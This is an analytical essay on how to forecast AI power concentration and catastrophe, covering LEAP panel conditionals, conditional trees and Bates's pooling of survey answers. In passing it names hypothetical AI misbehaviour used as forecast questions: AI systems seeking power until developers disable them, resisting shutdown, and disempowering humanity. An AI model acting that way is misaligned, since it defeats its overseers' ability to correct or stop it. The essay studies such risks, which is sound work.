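For AI power concentration, an analyst could ask forecasters seed questions, such as whether a company will restrict access to its next model if that model passes a certain test, or whether an army will buy an autonomous system if a rival does. With enough of these questions, the analyst could check whether events given a conditional probability of 60% happened about 60% of the time when their conditions were met. A good record would still be limited evidence of accuracy on question 4, because none of the seed questions would involve a world as unfamiliar as one with both exclusive access and loyal AI.

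## What have conditional forecasts about AI found so far?

The most relevant conditional forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. The institute's earlier studies asked more detailed conditional questions, but about human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. None of this work appears to report the probability of one risk factor for AI power concentration given another, such as loyal AI given exclusive access.

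### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys the general public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), many of the wave's questions were conditional on scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

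The institute also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which describes them in more detail. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly an army or a ministry would adopt it.

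The question about democracy is how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian. China and Russia are in that class now. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. In the panel's questions, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period before the period ends.

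| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | About 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Four or more of the ten economies authoritarian by 2040 | Not in the summary | About 25% |
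| Five or more of the ten economies authoritarian by 2040 | Not in the summary | 5% |

### What the 25% means

Without any condition on AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay at about two through 2040. The 25% does not necessarily show an increase on this, because it is the probability of an outcome in the upper tail, while the forecast of two is a median. A forecaster who thinks that AI progress makes no difference could give both answers, with a median of two authoritarian states and a 25% chance of four or more.

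The written explanations suggest that most of the panel's pessimists didn't think that. Those who gave higher counts argued that rapid progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression, and makes new political outcomes possible, mostly undemocratic ones. This is some evidence for the direction of the link, but measuring its strength would require knowing the chance of four or more authoritarian states under slow progress, or with no condition.

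The panel's two figures for rapid progress are also relevant to dependence between countries. Suppose China and Russia stay authoritarian and each of the eight democracies has the same chance of backsliding. If the eight outcomes are independent given rapid progress, a 12% chance for each gives a 25% chance that at least two backslide and a 6% chance that at least three do. The panel's figure for three was 5%, so its answers don't require any link between the countries beyond the shared scenario, but they don't rule one out. If two of the eight were much more fragile than the rest, a third backsliding could be far less likely under independence, and the 5% would then suggest some further dependence.

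Authoritarian backsliding is also different from AI power concentration. A government can dismantle a democracy without AI, and the leaders of an AI company could gain enormous unchecked power while elections continue and the index barely changes. Karger and colleagues measured concentration of wealth. Their economists expected the wealthiest 10% of American households to hold 80% of wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but a tenth of households is far too many people to count as a small group.

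### How likely did the panel think rapid progress was?

To check the conditional answers against the unconditional ones, we need the probabilities the panel gave each scenario. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

The forum author titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the panel had answered a question about what percentage of panelists will choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress, so these figures are probably not the probabilities they appear to be. Suppose somebody thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Their best answer is 23% × 90% + 77% × 20%, or 36%. Someone with the same expectations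 about the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

The institute corrected the wording but defended the format, arguing that the panel's future votes can be counted, whereas nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". It also said that the problem had no large effect on the report's main findings. That seems fair for the report as a whole, but the probability of rapid progress is still missing. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and some respondents may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead of forecasting the votes.

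Another survey of the same panel allows a rough check of the 23% figure for the rapid scenario. In Wave 8, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20% by 2039. AGI had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The rapid scenario also covers physical work and has a deadline nine years earlier, so one would expect its probability to be well below 20%. The comparison is loose because a scenario can be the best match without being met in full, and because the 23% is an average, so a few high answers can raise it.

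In the economic study, Karger and colleagues did ask respondents directly for the probability of each scenario. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate and rapid progress combined, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. These respondents are a different sample, and the combined figure doesn't show how likely they thought rapid progress was on its own.

### Can the answers be reconciled?

The conditional and unconditional forecasts can be consistent, but too easily for this to be a real test. If rapid progress has a 23% chance, the overall probability of four or more authoritarian states must be at least 23% × 25%, or about 5.8%. If rapid progress has only a 5% chance, the minimum is about 1.3%. An unconditional median of two is compatible with either probability, and with much higher ones.

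We would need the overall probability to know how strong the link is. If it were 10%, and the probability of rapid progress is 23%, the chance of four or more would be about 5.5% without rapid progress and four and a half times as high with it. If the overall probability were 20%, the chance without rapid progress would be 18.5%, and the link would be weak.

The catastrophe forecasts allow a slightly tighter calculation. If we assume that the panel's chance of catastrophe by 2050 under moderate progress lies between its answers for the other two scenarios, and use 28%, 49% and 23% as the scenario probabilities, the overall chance should be between 1.9% and 3.9%. The summary gives no unconditional forecast of an AI-related catastrophe to compare with this range.

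Even a mismatch wouldn't show that anybody had contradicted themselves. A median comes from whichever respondent happens to be in the middle for that question, and it can be a different person each time. Here are three invented forecasters who all give rapid progress a 50% chance:

| Forecaster (invented) | Event if progress is rapid | Event if it isn't | Event overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 6% |
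| B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 4% | 32% |
| Median | 20% | 4% | 20% |

All three are coherent, but the medians imply an overall probability of 12%, halfway between 20% and 4%, while the median overall probability is actually 20%. Averages would be consistent in this example, but only because all three give rapid progress the same probability.

The institute avoided this problem for one result, AI's share of total catastrophic risk, by calculating the share for each respondent before taking the median. The same procedure would work for the contrast between scenarios. The institute says rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe roughly fivefold, which fits the ratio of its medians for 2050 and 2100 (for 2030 the ratio is 12.5). The median of respondents' individual ratios could be larger or smaller.

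### From scenarios to joint probabilities

The scenarios play the same role as rapid progress in the earlier common-cause network, and could make backsliding and catastrophe dependent. To see how strongly, we can combine the panel's figures with some invented ones, marked with an asterisk. The calculation assumes the disputed scenario percentages are correct, and the two outcomes have different deadlines, 2040 and 2050.

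| Scenario | Probability | Four or more authoritarian states | AI-related catastrophe | Both, if independent given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28% | 5%* | 1% | 0.05% |
| Moderate | 49% | 10%* | 2%* | 0.20% |
| Rapid | 23% | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Overall | 100% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the two overall probabilities would give 0.29%, so accounting for the shared scenario increases the joint probability by a little under 40%. The increase is modest even though each outcome's probability differs fivefold between scenarios, mainly because the slow and rapid scenarios together have only about half of the total probability.

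The last column depends on an assumption for which the panel's answers provide no evidence. Without it, the chance of both outcomes could be anywhere from 0% to 5% within the rapid scenario, and from 0% to 2.4% over all the scenarios. Narrowing these ranges would require a question about one outcome given the other, and the Wave 9 summary reports none. It does include a conditional forecast about the date of a single event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

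Some of the panelists' reasoning suggests that outcomes remain linked within a scenario. Several expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. This would make a major harm event and a later catastrophe less likely to occur together than the scenario alone implies. Others thought AI was becoming involved in every way a catastrophe could happen.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, came closer to the missing kind of question in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict faster AI progress and its effects on society, given several hypothetical test results. A similar study could ask about loyal AI, given exclusive access.

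Surveys with direct questions about power have the same gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave the centralisation of power a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes even if society adopts pragmatic mitigations. They also put four other risks above 10%, and all 24 risks above 5%. If the 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be at least 78%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be little more than 10%. A policymaker can't work out from the separate figures which of these is closer to the truth.

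### Learning that progress is rapid is not the same as causing it

The institute says that its scenarios partly identify the additional risk from rapid progress. They don't fully isolate it because forecasters who imagine rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation, heavier investment or a fiercer race between countries.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose regulation is equally likely to be weak or strong, and progress is either rapid or slow.

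| Regulation (invented inputs) | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 6% | 3% |
| Strong | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |

Among futures with rapid progress, 80% have weak regulation, so the chance of catastrophe is 80% × 6% + 20% × 1% = 5%. Among futures with slow progress, it is 1%. These figures match the panel's medians for 2050, but at a given level of regulation, rapid progress only doubles the risk. If a government slowed progress without changing anything else, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 3% to 1.75%, not to the 1% a forecaster might expect.

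The cybercrime answers show that the panel treated the scenarios partly as evidence about earlier years. The median expert predicted $31 billion of losses in 2026 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and $25 billion if it is slow. AI's capabilities in 2030 can't cause losses in 2026, but a forecaster who learns that progress will be rapid by 2030 can reasonably infer that it was already fast in 2026, or that attackers were already adopting AI quickly.

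Still, some of the contrast is probably causal. Both optimists and pessimists about catastrophe wrote that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt, which is also a reason to expect weaker checks on a power grab.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), part of the institute's earlier work, examined what people would have to learn to change their minds about extinction. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each person first estimated the probability that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that would change this probability substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree.

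The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't. The resulting trees are simplified Bayesian networks. The main findings measure how informative each event is about extinction.

That measure, the value of information, is how much a forecaster expects their belief to change on learning the answer. An event scores low if it would change the belief a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would change the belief little. The researchers express the score as a percentage of the maximum possible.

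A worked example from the institute's other study makes the scale clearer. A person who gives catastrophe a 25% chance considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their probability of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Measured by mutual information, learning whether the event happens removes on average only about 5% of the person's uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will occur, even though the question looks very informative.

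| Question | Average score among superforecasters |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems administratively disempower people | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| An AI system seeks power and its developers have to disable it | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms | 0.28% |

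Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. Among later ones, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The platforms hadn't chosen their questions for this purpose, so the comparison doesn't show that they were bad at what they were trying to do.

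The second question in the table is the closest to power concentration. It resolves positively if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of the following:

- freeze assets for over a year, affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
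- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

A regime with loyal AI might do these things. But the question is meant to predict extinction, and it doesn't specify who gives the orders, so either a coup or a badly designed benefits system could count.

The experts, whose average probability of extinction was 17%, thought extinction more than twice as likely if administrative disempowerment happened than if it didn't. A reader found that surprising, because a frightening event could also make governments take the danger seriously. In reply, the Forecasting Research Institute team warned that only four to six experts had answered each question. They also noted that disempowerment might provoke a weaker reaction than deaths or be harder to recover from.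 A largely overlapping group thought that warning events that killed many people or did great damage would lower the risk. In a model of power concentration, then, even the sign of a link can depend on how one defines the event. For example, a visible coup attempt and a gradual loss of rights to automated systems might have opposite effects on outside checks.

### Would better evidence close the gap?

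That second group took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The subject was existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

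The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the new attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, so the discussions themselves moved the estimates by even less than these differences.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their beliefs the most. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous autonomous abilities, such as resisting shutdown outside a controlled environment. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

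The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon AI would far surpass people and how well society would respond. If the same is true of power concentration, a forecaster should ask for conditional probabilities with several deadlines. Two people could agree on how strongly exclusive access and loyal AI are linked but still disagree about whether both could exist by 2035.

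### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

In August 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened some of the extinction questions to the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the question about a population below 5,000, four of the most informative nearer-term indicators, and four conditional pairs. For each pair, forecasters estimate the probability of the population collapse if one indicator happens and if it doesn't.

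Each pair, combined with the forecast for its indicator, implies an overall probability of collapse. These four probabilities should agree with one another and with the direct forecast. But different people may answer each question, which could cause a mismatch in the same way as in the table of medians. Because every pair has the same outcome, the series can't show how likely the indicators are to occur together.

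Two Metaculus forecasts about democracy also look like a conditional comparison. In *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), 29 forecasters gave an estimate of 52.5% for 2040. In a separate question about how much democracy there will be five years after AGI, 36 forecasters gave an estimate of 13.2%. Readers would need to check that both questions use the same measure before concluding that forecasters expect AGI to cause a collapse of democracy, since a stricter definition of democracy would lower the second figure even if AGI had no effect.

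## Is disagreement between forecasters the same as dependence between events?

Disagreement is a difference between people's answers, while dependence is a relation between events within one set of beliefs. If some members of a panel are pessimistic about everything, the answers on exclusive access (X), loyal AI (L) and the failure of outside checks (F) will correlate across the panel, even if each member thinks the three events are independent. Conversely, if every member gives the full tree's answers, nobody disagrees, but they all think the events tend to occur together.

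Disagreement and dependence are still connected, because someone who doesn't know which panel members to believe should treat the events as dependent. Averaging the panel's answers to each question separately hides this dependence.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

Suppose each forecaster gives one event a probability a and another a probability b, and treats them as independent. That forecaster's joint probability is a × b. To average it over the panel, we write each answer as the panel's average plus a deviation, so that a = ā + d and b = b̄ + e. Then:

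a × b = ā × b̄ + ā × e + b̄ × d + d × e

Deviations from an average always average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear when we average over the panel. The average of d × e remains, and this is the covariance of the two sets of answers:

average of (a × b) = ā × b̄ + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if people who give one event an above-average probability tend to do the same for the other. Suppose half the panel gives X and L a probability of 5% each, and the other half gives them 35% each (invented figures). Everyone is 15 percentage points from the average of 20%, in the same direction for both events, so the covariance is 15% × 15% = 2.25%. The average joint probability is 20% × 20% + 2.25% = 6.25%. If the people who gave X 35% had given L 5%, and those who gave X 5% had given L 35%, the covariance would be −2.25% and the average joint probability only 1.75%.

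With F added, and the same two camps, the results are:

| Invented panel | X, L and F each | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic half | 5% | 0.01% |
| Pessimistic half | 35% | 4.29% |
| Average | 20% | 2.15% |

Averaging first and then multiplying gives the same 0.8% as full independence. The formula for three events adds to this 0.8% both each pair's covariance times the remaining event's average and the average product of all three deviations. That last term is zero here because the two halves cancel, so the total is 0.8% + 3 × 20% × 2.25% = 2.15%.

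### One person who is unsure whom to believe

For a government adviser who thinks each half of the panel is equally likely to be right, the question of who is right plays the same role as rapid progress in the common-cause network. If a group gains exclusive access, the adviser's probability that the pessimists are right rises from 50% to 50% × 35% / 20% = 87.5%, and the probability of loyal AI rises from 20% to about 31%. If loyal AI appears as well, the pessimists are almost certainly right (98%), and the chance that outside checks fail is about 34%. Multiplying the 20% probability of exclusive access by the conditional probabilities of loyal AI and failed checks gives 2.15% again.

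Exclusive access is evidence about which panel members to trust, so the adviser treats it as evidence about loyal AI, even though no panel member does. An adviser who averages the panel's answers and reports 0.8% assumes that nobody will ever learn from events which camp was right.

This reasoning holds only if the camps have rival views of the world. If the optimists habitually write small numbers and the pessimists large ones, the adviser might conclude that every probability is really about 20%, in which case 0.8% is correct. The camps might also have understood the questions differently. Forecasters' written reasons can help distinguish these cases.

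### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay on misaligned AI, shows how much this can matter with real answers. It estimates the chance that an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity if somebody builds AGI. It excludes AI that people deliberately direct to cause a catastrophe, so it is useful here only as an example of method. Bates wrote the essay for the Future Fund's contest, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists him among the winners of a later contest.

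Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain of six premises and surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. As in Carlsmith's report, each question was conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying a respondent's six answers gives that person's probability of catastrophe.

Besides those 42 products, Bates simulated 5,000 forecasts. For each one, he picked an answer to each premise at random from all the respondents and multiplied the six answers. One simulated forecast could therefore combine an optimist's answer about how hard alignment is with a pessimist's answer about whether people could contain a misaligned system. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations.

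Bates summarised the simulated forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, we convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the odds of all n forecasts, take the nth root, and convert back to a probability. This gave 1.6%. About 51% of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, and he concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is that low.

Bates contrasted the 1.6% with the 18.7% he got by averaging the answers to each premise and multiplying the averages. He attributed the difference to the fact that one very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers elsewhere can't compensate. But picking the answers independently makes their covariance zero, so the average of the products must equal the product of the averages. A reader asked Bates to check this with ordinary averages, and he got 9.7% for the product of the six averages and 9.65% for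 the average of the simulated forecasts. Uncertainty about the premises hadn't lowered the average risk. The 18.7% was higher only because Bates had used the geometric mean of odds for each premise, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%.

### The objection about optimism

Bates acknowledged that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, alignment might be easier if AGI came from emulating human brains. A reader objected that the respondents' answers were probably correlated too, because some people are generally more optimistic about AI.

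The reader imagined two respondents, one who gives each of the six premises 10% and another who gives each 99%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives overall probabilities of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead choose one of the two respondents' answers at random for each premise, each premise averages 54.5% and the product averages 2.6%. The reader thought two people were unlikely to differ in the same direction on all six premises by coincidence. If the pessimist turned out to be wrong about the first premise, we should trust their other answers less.

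Bates called this the strongest argument against his method and tabulated the correlations between the survey answers. He found more correlation than he would expect by chance, and more positive than negative correlation, which he accepted as some evidence for a general factor of optimism. But most of the correlation involved the premise about how difficult alignment is. He argued that his conclusion would still hold because merging some of the premises had hardly changed the geometric mean.

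The table is less reassuring than it looks, because with 42 respondents a correlation has to be about 0.3 to be statistically significant, and weaker correlations can add up across the 15 pairs that six premises make. Suppose, for illustration, that the answers to each premise average 68% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.2. The pairwise covariances alone would then make the average of the respondents' products about 40% higher than the product of the average answers.

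Merging premises is also a weak test. It combined two pairs of the six premises, leaving four, so it kept each respondent's answers together for only two of the 15 possible pairs, while general optimism would link a respondent's answers across all 15.

### What correlation changes

A better test is to keep all six of each respondent's answers together. Another reader suggested this, and Bates reported the results:

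| | Average probability | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers lowered the average risk by nearly half, though the rows would differ slightly even without correlation because some respondents skipped questions. Bates said the correlation might be lowering his result by about 50%, which he didn't consider decisive when the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

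His headline figure changed less than the average because the geometric mean barely depends on correlation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are correlated. If nobody had skipped a question, the geometric mean of the probabilities would therefore be exactly the same in both rows. The geometric mean of the odds rises a little, because odds increase faster than probabilities when the probabilities are high. So the stability of the 1.6% figure is poor evidence that correlation doesn't matter.

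Positive correlation also widens the spread of the estimates. In the two-camp example, keeping the answers together gives 0.01% half the time and 4.29% the other half. Mixing them gives each extreme only one time in eight and intermediate values otherwise, which lowers the standard deviation from 2.1 percentage points to 1.3. Bates may therefore be right that very low estimates are common, but his method understates how often very high ones occur.

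His claim that the risk is probably below 3% also depends on which estimates he uses. Only about 35–40% of the simulated forecasts were below 3% in his two sensitivity analyses, one using only the self-described experts and the other using adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers.

The choice of average mattered even more than the mixing. About 7.6% of the simulated forecasts put the risk above 35%. If each forecast is equally likely to be right, these alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7%, which is already more than 1.6%. The adviser has the same problem, since the geometric mean of odds for the two camps is only 0.24%. Defenders of the geometric mean replied that it had outperformed the average probability in two large comparisons of forecasting methods. That is a reason to consider it for pooling complete forecasts, which would give 2.3% here, but it doesn't justify mixing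 people's answers first. One of these defenders agreed that the essay's main fault was treating the premises as independent.

### How to pool a panel's answers

An analyst should keep each respondent's answers together and calculate that person's joint probability before pooling anything. This is necessary even if the questions were conditional. Suppose the two camps also believe the events are dependent, with these invented answers:

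| | X | L given X | F given X and L | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic half | 5% | 10% | 15% | 0.08% |
| Pessimistic half | 35% | 60% | 70% | 14.7% |
| Simple average | 20% | 35% | 42.5% | 7.4% |

Multiplying the averages of the first three columns gives 3.0%, less than half the correct average of 7.4%. An analyst who needs a single P(L|X) for the panel should weight each person's answer by the probability they gave X. The pessimists then have seven times the optimists' weight, and P(L|X) is about 54% instead of 35%. Weighting the answers for P(F|X and L) by each person's joint probability of X and L gives about 69%. Multiplying the average P(X) by these two weighted averages gives the correct 7.4%.

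Medians for each question, like those from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, can't replace the individual answers either. Organisers who want to let others calculate joint probabilities should publish anonymised answers with one row per respondent, or at least calculate them themselves. They should also make sure respondents answer every question, because a missing answer leaves that person's joint probability undefined.

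Keeping each respondent's answers together also limits the influence of outliers. If one of 42 respondents gives near-zero answers to three of six questions, that person makes only 2.4% of the results extremely low. Mixing answers from different respondents puts at least one of those near-zero answers in about 7% of the simulated forecasts. When Bates removed extreme answers, including the lowest 10%, his geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

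The analyst should report the pooled figure with the spread of the individual joint probabilities and explain which average produced it. For the panel in the last table, "7.4% on average, with half at 0.08% and half at 14.7%" is more informative than 7.4% alone, because it shows that nobody on the panel believes 7.4%. But the spread describes people's opinions, and Bates was wrong to read it as the chance of living in a safe or dangerous world. Two respondents can both answer 50%, one because they think the outcome depends on luck and the other because they are unsure whether the problem is almost hopeless or almost trivial. To tell them apart, the analyst has to ask what each would conclude if the first risk factor occurred.
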